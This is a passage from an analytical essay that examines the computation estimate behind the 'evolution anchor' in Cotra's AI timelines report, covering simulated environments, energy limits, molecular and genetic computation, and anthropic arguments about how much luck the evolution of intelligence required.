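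Most of the difference in computation per neuron also comes from the choice of animals, rather than from a disagreement about how to simulate a nerve cell. A nematode neuron has about 25 synapses and a fruit fly neuron about 360. Cotra's rule of roughly one FLOP per synapse per second would therefore give 360 FLOP/s or a little more for each fruit fly neuron, within a factor of three of the 2012 figure for simple neurons. Her method would give about 10^44 FLOP if applied to Shulman and Bostrom's animals for a billion years.

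The two estimates therefore use nearly the same figure for the computation a small brain performs. They differ in how many insect-sized brains they count, and the true number is probably in between, because Shulman and Bostrom deliberately overstate the size of the average insect's brain and Cotra leaves insects out. Cotra's total is close to the 3 × 10^41 that Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give for their most abstract neurons, at 1 FLOP/s each, but this is a coincidence, since she used a more detailed model for far fewer neurons.

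### The spread around 10^41

A factor of 3,000 is small next to the uncertainty that Cotra built into the anchor. She first allowed for errors in her inputs and for artificial networks being better or worse than brains. She then multiplied the result by a second distribution, which has a median of one, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and a longer tail towards small values. If we ignore the skew, this second step alone spreads two thirds of the probability between 10^36 and 10^46 FLOP. The second distribution expresses her judgement about how human methods compare with natural selection, so a more accurate count of worms could not narrow it much.

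Cotra thought there was a good case for lowering the anchor's median. Natural populations grow as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs. Survival in the wild is also a noisy test of ability, and an engineer could design cleaner ones. She left the median at 10^41 anyway, partly to keep the report simple.

Her other reasons for leaving the median alone are of mixed quality. She may have undercounted, since the cells that preceded true neurons should perhaps be included, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She calls leaving the median alone an "easy fudge" to make up for this. She also points out that lowering it by several orders of magnitude would put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon one. That would be odd, because the evolution anchor is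 supposed to describe a world where our methods work worse than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which calculates how to adjust every parameter at once. This is a sensible way to keep the six hypotheses in order, but it has nothing to do with biology, so the median of 10^41 partly reflects the anchor's role in the forecast as well as the worms.

### Where the 10% comes from

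Cotra's 10% weight on the evolution anchor is the difference between two other probabilities she estimated. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods, and about an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount, or less, would be enough.

Cotra's 10% is her probability that the evolution anchor gives the right distribution for the *smallest sufficient* amount of computation. The probability that 10^41 FLOP would be enough is much higher. Her weights imply that it is roughly 80%, because the anchors that predict less computation put most of their probability well below 10^41.

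Her main evidence for the 90% was that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* at a very high level, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Animal brains, at a combined 10^25 FLOP/s, perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. Cotra argued that if engineers were no better than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. The comparison understates evolution's efficiency a little, since AlphaStar learned one game, began by imitating human players, and never had to grow a body or find food. It still shows that training can take far less computation than evolution when people have already specified the task.

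Cotra put the chance that none of the anchors would be enough at 10%. She said she could understand someone who put it at 25%, but not someone who put it at 50% or more. Others thought she gave evolution too much weight. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would have cut that weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

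### A date near the end of the century

To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra projected the price of computation, spending on training runs and improvements in algorithms. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra's projections have the price halving about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation required every two years, up to a total reduction of five orders of magnitude, so the median falls from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to 10^36 by 2100.

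The anchor implies a median date for transformative AI of around 2090 or a little later. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gives its result in *Forecasting transformative AI* as about a 50% chance by 2100.

A rough reconstruction shows that the date is not very reliable. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so after six orders of magnitude of progress it would buy 10^23. If the American economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its output in 2100 will be about 2 trillion dollars, enough to buy 2 × 10^35 FLOP, a fifth of the 10^36 required. The uncertainty in that requirement spans at least five orders of magnitude, so a fivefold shortfall leaves the odds close to even, in line with Karnofsky's figure.

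By about 2070, all the fast trends have reached their limits. After that, the largest affordable training run grows only as fast as the economy, and at 3% a year a tenfold increase takes 78 years. A tenfold higher requirement would therefore move the median date well into the next century, but it would lower the probability of success by 2100 by only about eight percentage points. Astral Codex Ten got a similar result by changing several settings in Cotra's spreadsheet, including a lower spending limit and slower economic growth. The median for the whole forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but the evolution anchor now implied that transformative AI would probably not arrive this century.

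Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, which has since been several times faster than she assumed. For the evolution anchor, the limit on total progress matters more than its speed. If the computation required halves every two years, progress reaches the limit of five orders of magnitude in only 33 years. Faster progress would reach the same limit sooner.

### Upper bound or best guess

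Karnofsky considers the evolution analysis "very conservative", because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error. He also thinks it should persuade people who believe that human brains reason in some unique way, because natural selection produced whatever is unique about them and a re-run should produce it again. In a second essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the report's value lies in statements about which dates would be surprising. He would be "significantly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, partly because as much computation as evolution used should be affordable by then.

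This uses 10^41 FLOP as a loose upper bound, whereas the weighted forecast uses it as a guess at the actual requirement. Someone who becomes more confident that 10^41 FLOP is enough should expect transformative AI sooner, since larger requirements become less likely. But Ahuja and Schmidt, despite describing the evolution anchor as an upper bound, point out that giving it more weight makes the forecast later. This is because the weight measures confidence that the requirement is about 10^41 FLOP.

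Using 10^41 as a best guess assumes that human methods are *about* as efficient as natural selection, which is how Cotra states the hypothesis, while using it as an upper bound assumes that they are *at least* as efficient, which is how Ahuja and Schmidt put it. The second assumption is much easier to believe. Cotra's points about oversized populations and noisy selection support it but count against the first, and she says she doubts that the evolution anchor is the most appropriate one.

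Paul Christiano, an adviser on the report, briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that ours typically cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture. Cotra used this to raise the lifetime anchor. I think the comparison fits that anchor better than it fits the evolution anchor, although it might seem to threaten even the weaker premise, since our search methods could be as inferior to nature's as our artefacts are. A child's ability to learn is a product that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining, whereas natural selection itself is a much cruder process that engineers have more room to improve on.

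The bound also holds only if simulating bodies and surroundings takes little computation, or if engineers make up for it elsewhere.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that any soft upper bound assumes the method can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thought was probably false of the neural networks of the time (quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*). A method that stops improving short of that level will fail no matter how much computation it gets. Karnofsky replied that something close to existing methods would probably work, especially with decades of further innovation. Natural selection is at least known to have worked once, but Cotra's hypothesis applies evolution's computation to a different method, so that success doesn't automatically carry over.

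The same reply quotes Cotra's own reading of her overall forecast. She recognised that it should be too pessimistic in one respect, because someone may find a cheaper route before the one she modelled becomes affordable. Other considerations suggested that it was too optimistic, and she called the result "a rough central estimate".

Karnofsky's claim that evolution's computation will be affordable by 2100 also depends on what counts as computation. On the assumptions above, the largest training run in 2100 performs about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, nearly six orders of magnitude less than 10^41. The gap nearly closes only if we add five orders of magnitude for better algorithms. That adjustment is reasonable in a forecast about training neural networks, where a better algorithm does the same job with fewer operations. It doesn't automatically apply to re-running evolution, because a better way of training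 networks doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm's 7,500 synapses. At two dollars an hour for an H100, the full 10^41 FLOP would cost about 6 × 10^22 dollars in 2026, or some 500 million years of world output.

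## The cost of simulating bodies and surroundings

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. It leaves out the worms' bodies, the soil they crawl through and the food they eat. Nuño Sempere objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that a neuron's behaviour depends on what stimulates it, so a program that simulates neurons must also simulate what happens around the animal. His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Running AlphaGo requires keeping track of the board as well as the neural network.

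Sempere doubted only that 10^41 FLOP would be enough for a literal re-run of evolution. He didn't dispute the number of worms, and he thought such a re-run would very probably produce something as intelligent as a human. He reports a useful scale from a conversation with Misha Yagudin. If the surroundings add 10% to the computation, the error is within the model's precision. Doubling the computation is concerning, and multiplying it by ten makes the estimate a mistake. A factor of 10^10 would be "a disaster".

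Sempere was unsure how much computation the simulated environment would need. His examples ranged from the video game *Minecraft*, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might be too much for any existing supercomputer. He suggested identifying the crudest world in which natural selection could plausibly produce intelligence, then calculating the computation needed to run it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify such a world and gave up. Once they began shrinking the planet and its population, they had to guess what evolution might have needed rather than measure what it used.

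They did calculate what Sempere's two examples would add. Running *Minecraft*'s hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running an older weather supercomputer for as long would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Each is at most a few trillionths of 10^41, which makes the objection look trivial.

But animals couldn't evolve in either world. *Minecraft* simulates the area around a player and the few creatures in it, and the calculation uses one copy of the game for all 10^21 worms. With a copy for every ten thousand worms, the games would take 5 × 10^44 FLOP over Cotra's 10^16 seconds. The weather program divides the atmosphere into columns about 10 kilometres wide, so a whole forest fits inside one. It needs about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day, or 5 × 10^11 per simulated second. Halving the width of the columns takes roughly eight times as much computation, because there are four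 times as many columns and the program has to update them twice as often. At that rate, simulating the air alone in columns a millimetre wide, about the length of a nematode, would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP per simulated second and 5 × 10^48 in total, which is close to Yagudin's disaster.

### Large networks and small worms

Elsewhere in her report, Cotra assumed for all six of her anchors that running the model takes the overwhelming majority of the computation, and her formula has no term for the environment. That assumption is clearly right for a model that learns from text, images or video, since its "environment" is a collection of files. She also thought that some abstract mathematical environments might be rich enough to support very intelligent agents while taking almost no computation to run, although she wasn't confident that they would be enough.

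She was less sure about rich simulated worlds. As she understood it, programs that play video games used about as much computation as the games themselves, and she expected the programs' computation to grow at least as fast as that of the games. If the agents have to deal with other intelligent agents, those can be copies of the same model. Similarly, in evolution, the most demanding part of an animal's surroundings may be other animals, whose brains are already counted.

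Sempere's own example, AlphaGo, supports her. Its network performed billions of operations to evaluate a position, while updating the board after a move took a few thousand at most. Shulman and Bostrom relied on cases like this when they argued that abstract surroundings could be enough for artificial evolution.

But the comparison depends on the size of the agent. Cotra's brain-sized network performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of activity, and giving it its own copy of *Minecraft* would add one part in 20,000 to that. A total of 10^41 FLOP would train such a network for 10^25 seconds, and the game would take 5 × 10^36 FLOP over that time, which is negligible. A nematode's nervous system performs only 10^4 FLOP/s, so its copy of *Minecraft* would take 50 million times as much computation as the nervous system itself.

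Sempere's objection therefore matters little if 10^41 FLOP is the computation used to train a large network, but it is very serious if 10^41 FLOP is the computation needed to re-run evolution with worms. Yagudin noticed that Cotra's wording allows both readings, although her comparison of human methods with natural selection fits the first better. A commenter on Sempere's post suggested that the anchor might correspond to an AI playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. But anyone who trusts 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound because natural selection succeeded needs the second reading, since natural selection never trained a large network on simple games.

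Simple games may also not select for intelligence at all. Agents can pass a series of short tests with tricks that work only on those tests. In nature, organisms also suffer from mistakes whose effects take years to appear, and those effects take the most computation to simulate.

Replaying recorded data instead of simulating the surroundings takes almost no computation, but it works less well for an animal that acts. If a worm turns left where the recorded worm turned right, the recording doesn't contain what it would have met. A lookup table of every possible response from the surroundings would be gigantic, and filling it in would probably take more work than simulating the world.

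### A computer for every ten-metre square

Another commenter on the post tried to show that a decent world fits within Cotra's total. The worms' nervous systems take 10^25 FLOP/s, so spending another 4 × 10^24 on their surroundings raises the total by only 40%, which is well within the anchor's uncertainty. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres:

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 square metres = 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre.

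A square ten metres on a side therefore gets 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^12. The commenter compared this to a high-end graphics card and thought it would probably be enough for the physics and graphics of each square. The comparison is a little generous, because the best consumer cards of 2022 reached about 10^12 FLOP/s only with double-precision numbers and were tens of times faster with the single-precision numbers that games use. Still, 10^12 FLOP/s is enough to run a detailed game in each square, and the squares cover the whole planet, including the oceans.

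The budget looks much less adequate when we divide it among the animals. Cotra's 10^21 worms come to 200 million per square, which leaves 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's body and everything it touches. The commenter did the same calculation and rounded the result up to 10,000 FLOP/s.

A simple mechanical model of *C. elegans* divides the worm's body into 48 segments joined by springs. If updating a segment takes 100 operations, moving the whole worm forward by one time step takes about 5,000. The budget is slightly too small for even one step per second, and simulating a wriggling body takes something like a thousand. At that rate, the bodies would take 5 × 10^6 FLOP/s per worm and about 5 × 10^43 FLOP over the whole of evolution, which is 500 times the anchor. This estimate excludes soil, bacteria and any chemical trails for the worm to follow.

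Giving every worm a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to 10^48. The commenter didn't think worms mattered much, and preferred to give a card to each human-sized creature. Ten billion such creatures could have 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. This is a sensible way to design an experiment, but Cotra's total consists of worms' nervous systems, and if worms don't matter enough to need bodies, it is hard to see why their nervous systems should be counted. An engineer can leave worms out and may well save computation, but the estimate then becomes a guess about which animals evolution needed rather than a measurement of what evolution did.

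The commenter suggested that the simulation would need less computation if the planet were a tenth of the Earth's size, with more of it habitable, and that the program could devote most of its computation to the places where animals are. Sempere replied that things move from one square to the next, so the squares can't run independently, and that a world simulated in detail only where there are animals might not stay consistent. Storing the state of the empty regions also takes memory. These difficulties are real, though game developers routinely deal with milder versions of them.

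Another objection is that Cotra's forecast reduction to 10^36 FLOP by 2100 relies on better training algorithms, which wouldn't make soil and water any easier to simulate. The commenter's simulated surroundings take 4 × 10^40 FLOP in all. If that figure stayed the same while the computation for the brains fell as forecast, the surroundings would go from a negligible addition in 2020 to 40,000 times as much computation as the brains by 2100.

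The commenter eventually accepted that simulating the surroundings might add a few orders of magnitude. This hardly matters to someone who uses the anchor as a very loose upper bound, but it matters more to people who expect AI this century because they think re-running evolution will be feasible by then. The increase could delay that date by decades or even centuries.

### The search through brain designs

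According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Jennifer Lin listed three things in her review of Cotra's report that a re-run of evolution needs besides neurons. Two of them are a complex environment and simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, that connect brains to it. Given the state of virtual reality, she didn't expect either to be a technical obstacle, but she thought they could take up a significant fraction of the computation.

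Lin's third requirement is a space of brain designs as broad as the one evolution searched. Neural networks in 2020 mostly passed signals in one direction through a fixed set of layers. Brains have feedback connections everywhere, their cells follow more complicated rules, and their wiring changes over a lifetime. She thought evolution's space was much larger than the space of 2020 algorithms, and that nobody yet knew how to specify it. If an engineer searches a narrower space that contains no workable design, more computation won't help.

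Lin suggested measuring the search space and then estimating how much computation various methods would need to search it, with exhaustive search as an upper bound. That bound is too large to be useful, since Baum's figure of 80 million bits for human DNA allows about 10^24,000,000 possible programs. Dawkins's program also showed that the size of a space is a poor guide to how hard it is to search. The difficulty depends on whether small improvements lead all the way to a good design, and Lin's proposal offers no way to measure that.

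The point about narrow spaces is stronger, and it applies particularly to the shortcuts. A faithful re-run would evolve genomes that grow into brains, so it would search the same space of designs as evolution did, but it would also have to simulate growth. An engineer who avoids that computation by evolving wiring diagrams directly has to decide in advance what a wiring diagram may contain. Ahuja and Schmidt did not try to quantify this, and probably no one could at present.

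### How much computation sunlight can pay for

The energy available on Earth limits how much computation anything on it could have performed, so one can estimate an upper bound without counting animals. The forecaster Ege Erdil made this calculation in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a post about the role of luck in evolution.

It relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states of the cell become one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the lost disorder to reappear elsewhere as heat. For each bit the heat is at least

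E = k × T × ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, a bit takes 2.9 × 10^-21 joules to erase. Computers can in theory avoid this cost by never erasing anything, but ordinary computers erase bits constantly.

Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's steps, which are easiest to follow in this order:

1. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, this would pay for 10^47 erasures.
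2. The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, where each erasure takes a hundred times more energy. That leaves 10^45.
3. A FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
4. Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
5. Evolution makes use of only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sunlight.

The deductions leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil chose 10^36, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, and considered this large enough to be safe.

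Only the first two steps are based on physics. They imply a limit of about 10^54 erasures in a billion years, and the other nine orders of magnitude come from Erdil's judgement. Steps 3 and 4 seem reasonable. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Each FLOP then takes about seven million times the energy of one ideal erasure, which is near the low end of the 10^6 to 10^8 that steps 3 and 4 together imply. An Nvidia H100 chip, which uses about 700 watts, takes 240 million times the energy of an ideal erasure per FLOP. According to a reply to Erdil's post, part of the gap arises because a switch needs about 50 times Landauer's minimum to work reliably, and most of the energy in a real machine goes into moving signals along wires.

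Ahuja and Schmidt proposed replacing Landauer's limit with the measured efficiency of people. They argued that a joule yields more computation in a human brain than the average joule of sunlight does, because most sunlight only warms rocks and water. Treating all the sunlight as if brains had used it should therefore give an upper bound. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole body, which also spends energy on muscles and digestion. Both are below Cotra's 10^41, so they offered 2 × 10^40 as a tighter upper bound for the anchor.

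These numbers don't follow from the method Ahuja and Schmidt describe. Over a billion years the Earth absorbs 4 × 10^33 joules, which at the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule is 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A body running on 100 watts gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. The published figures are two to three million times smaller, and the text of the report doesn't explain the difference. The accompanying spreadsheet may include further deductions, or the figures may contain an error. Ahuja and Schmidt labelled the work a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, and it would be unwise to lower the anchor based on it.

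Their idea gives a more useful answer if we follow the energy from sunlight to nervous systems. Photosynthesis captures about 4 × 10^21 joules a year, a thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. If animals use a tenth of that, and their nervous systems use 3% of what the animals get, nervous systems have about 10^19 joules a year. At the human brain's efficiency, that is enough for 6 × 10^32 FLOP a year, or about 4 × 10^41 FLOP over the 600 million years since neurons appeared. The two percentages are rough guesses, and a worm's neurons may be more or less efficient than ours. But the result is within a factor of four of Cotra's, even though it doesn't depend on the number of worms, and it makes a total anywhere near 10^45 FLOP for animal brains hard to believe.

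None of this bounds the computation needed to simulate the surroundings. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. For example, a computer has to do a great deal of arithmetic to predict where the water goes when a wave breaks on a beach, although the wave itself does none. Energy would be a problem even without simulating waves. At the efficiency of an H100, 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules, as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in about 18,000 years.

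### Simulating every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the pseudonymous Meandering moose, rejects counting only the computation in brains. When a person learns, brain activity makes the brain more capable, so it makes sense to count that activity and ignore the heart. Evolution improves DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect the future of its DNA only by affecting whether the animal survives and reproduces, which also depends on its heart, its gut and the weather. On this view, neural computation has no special role in evolution, and a true upper bound has to include the organisms and their environment down to the level of molecules.

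The estimate starts from 10^28 atoms per person, multiplies by 10^10 people and then by 10^6 for all other life and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP.

The post gives 10^40 for the number of atoms, although its inputs imply 10^44, and 10^70 for the final answer. Ahuja and Schmidt also use 10^60 for the final answer and treat 10^70 as a probable typo. The post's comparison with Cotra repeats the mistake, putting the new estimate at about 10^30 times hers when the correct ratio is 10^19.

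The inputs are very rough. The atmosphere alone contains about 2 × 10^44 atoms, and the oceans contain about a thousand times more, so 10^44 atoms would cover all living things and half the air but not the oceans. The assumed rate of one operation per second is a far bigger problem, as the author partly recognises. Programs that simulate molecules must update every atom about 10^15 times per simulated second, because chemical bonds vibrate that fast. Each update takes at least a hundred operations to calculate the forces from neighbouring atoms. A real molecular simulation on this scale would therefore take 10^77 FLOP or more.

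Even 10^60 operations are out of reach, because at the brain's energy efficiency they would take 2 × 10^46 joules, more than a hundred times what the Sun will emit in its lifetime. The author concludes that producing AI by re-running evolution is essentially impossible with present kinds of computer, but does not conclude that AI itself is impossible, and recommends being less certain about when it will arrive.

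Neural computation had no privileged position in natural selection, but that doesn't mean an engineer has to simulate atoms. Selection depends on whether the animal survives, and for most organs a few numbers are enough to predict that. A program can represent a gut by the energy it delivers per meal and a heart by how fast the animal tires. The inside of a rock hardly changes in a million years, so a program can store it once and reuse it. The purpose of the simulation is to find out which brains behave intelligently, so brains are harder to summarise, and neural computation has a privileged position for the engineer.

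Summarising part of the simulation risks leaving out something that matters. With 10^60 or 10^77 FLOP, one could be fairly sure of having left nothing out, but these amounts are so large that the resulting bound is no guide to what people might actually build.

### Computation inside cells

At a scale between brains and atoms, cells copy DNA, transcribe it into RNA, and switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings. This activity looks more like information processing than the vibration of a water molecule does. If it counts as computation, the brain's contribution looks tiny by comparison.

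Hanna Landenmark and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the biosphere contains about 5 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA. They multiplied this by the speed at which an enzyme transcribes DNA, around 30 bases per second, to get a potential processing speed of roughly 10^39 "nucleotide operations" per second. At that rate, a billion years would take 3 × 10^55 operations.

Living things can't work anywhere near that fast. The multiplication assumes an enzyme at work on every base pair, although each enzyme covers dozens of them. Energy is also a limit. Adding one base to a strand of RNA takes about 10^-19 joules, so 10^39 additions per second would need 10^20 watts, about 800 times all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If life used all the energy from photosynthesis to process DNA and RNA, it could perform about 4 × 10^40 operations a year, or 4 × 10^49 in a billion years. Cells use most of their energy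 for other things, especially making proteins, so the true number is lower, but it would still exceed Cotra's total by several orders of magnitude.

A simulation could skip most of these operations, because nearly every cell in a worm carries a copy of the same genome, and a program needs to store it only once per worm. The genome of *C. elegans* has 10^8 base pairs, and the worm takes about three and a half days to mature. Copying the genome once per generation, at one operation per base, averages about 300 operations per second, which is 3% of what Cotra allowed for the worm's nervous system. The DNA processing inside bacteria matters even less, because a simulation of worms that eat bacteria needs to track only the number of bacteria.

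Growth is the part that may belong in the estimate. Cells build a brain by controlling which genes are active where. *C. elegans* has about 1,000 cells and 20,000 genes. A program that updated the activity of every gene in every cell once a minute, with ten operations per update, would use about 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s per worm, or 300 times the allowance for the nervous system. Over evolutionary history, that comes to 3 × 10^43 FLOP. Simpler growth rules might work with far less computation. If not, growing the worms would take about as much computation as moving their bodies, and together they would bring the total to nearly 10^44 FLOP.

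The estimates in the table cover either Cotra's 10^16 seconds (about 320 million years) or 600 million to a billion years. The difference in length changes the estimates by a factor of two or three at most.

| Estimate | Total (FLOP unless stated) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Minecraft* hardware, Ahuja and Schmidt | 5 × 10^27 | One small game world running for a billion years |
| Energy at the body's and brain's efficiency, as published by Ahuja and Schmidt | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 | Intended upper bounds on neural computation |
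| The same, recalculated from all absorbed sunlight | 4 × 10^46 and 2 × 10^47 | Computation if people's bodies or brains had used all the sunlight |
| A computer per ten-metre square | 4 × 10^40 | Game-like surroundings for the whole planet |
| Cotra | 10^41 | Activity of all nervous systems |
| Energy available to nervous systems | 4 × 10^41 | The same activity, estimated from photosynthesis |
| Gene activity in growing worms | 3 × 10^43 | Simulated development of 10^21 worms |
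| Simple mechanical worms | 5 × 10^43 | Simulated bodies of 10^21 worms, without surroundings |
| Erdil | 10^45 | Computation that evolution could have drawn from sunlight |
| Photosynthesis spent entirely on DNA and RNA | 4 × 10^49 nucleotide operations | Ceiling on genetic processing in all cells |
| Landauer's limit at 300 K | 10^54 bit erasures | Ceiling on irreversible computation powered by sunlight |
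| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, corrected | 10^60 | One operation per second for each of 10^44 atoms |
| Molecular simulation of the same atoms | 10^77 or more | The motion of every atom |

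## What the fossil record says about luck

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is for a planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. If only one in a million similar planets does so, an engineer who starts afresh after each failure would need a million simulations on average, or 10^47 FLOP. A 95% chance of success would take about three times as much.

Intelligence evolved on Earth, but that doesn't rule out luck. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so bats are good evidence that it isn't. Intelligence is different because anyone who wonders how hard it is to evolve must live on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only those who came to exist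 can look at the evidence. How much it weakens the evidence depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers still dispute.

### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Each person has a numbered room and can't see the others. Everyone knows these rules. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

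The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the observers you might have turned out to be. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to get one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails:

P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101.

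Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up with a 50% probability of heads.

The same reasoning applies if the rooms are planets. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Under SSA, our existence is therefore not evidence for either possibility. Other facts about Earth can still help us choose between hypotheses. If we thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers also have echolocating animals, finding bats would make the second hypothesis 100 times as likely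 as the first.

SIA, by contrast, favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, because there are that many times more observers like us if intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is wrong. However, if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would appear as late as ours, 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, and we might expect to see aliens. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with it evolving on only one planet in 10^1000.

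SIA has consequences that are hard to accept. Anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of that universe. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes".

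SSA has a problem too, because nobody knows how to choose the reference class. If you count only people who find themselves in the first ten rooms, your answer to the coin toss stays at 50%. SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument. A person chosen at random from all the humans who will ever live is unlikely to be among the very earliest, so the argument concludes that humanity probably won't have an enormous future population. Many people find it absurd to predict extinction from birth order, and some philosophers defend SIA because it cancels the argument.

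Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to keep the useful part of SSA without the problem of reference classes. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person at random from everyone who exists. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. A larger Welsh population gives Alice more chances to exist, while a larger combined population makes a random pick less likely to be her. The product is proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population, whatever its size. If Alice started out thinking every share equally likely, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

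Because the total drops out, this method doesn't favor theories just because they predict more people. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough, but they leave the formal theory for later. Anyone who accepts their method also accepts SSA, so our existence alone still can't show that intelligence evolves easily.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), by Daniel Whitmire, disputes an earlier step. The usual argument gives life on Earth a probability of 1, whether or not life starts easily, because we already know that life exists here. Whitmire objects that by this reasoning, no fact we already knew could ever support a theory. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) agrees with him and evaluates the evidence as if life had not yet begun. From that standpoint, life on Earth is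 more probable if life starts easily.

This is a fair objection to setting the probability at 1 merely because the evidence is old, but the usual argument has a better reason for doing so. In a universe with enough planets, life appears somewhere on either hypothesis, and its descendants find themselves there. If we instead ask how probable success was on this particular planet, we favour easy evolution by the same enormous factor as SIA does, which is hard to accept for the same reasons.

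For someone who accepts SIA, the fossil record hardly matters next to a factor of 10^1000. Under SSA it matters a great deal.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved once among their own ancestors, but they may not find anything like it on other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, where separate lineages evolve the same ability, is therefore much better evidence of how much luck intelligence required.

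Octopuses, which Moravec also cited, are the most distant case. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet they have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split from our line about 100 million years ago, and one review that Shulman and Bostrom cite rates their abilities as comparable to those of non-human great apes.

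Three lineages would be very unlikely to get this far if each needed a one-in-a-million accident. So evolving a crow's brain from a simple nervous system was probably not very hard, at least for the descendants of that worm.

That last condition matters because the common ancestor may itself have been a lucky accident. Eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. The ancestral worm's nervous system may likewise have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. Some biologists think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which would suggest that neurons are easier to evolve but wouldn't show that both kinds can evolve into large brains.

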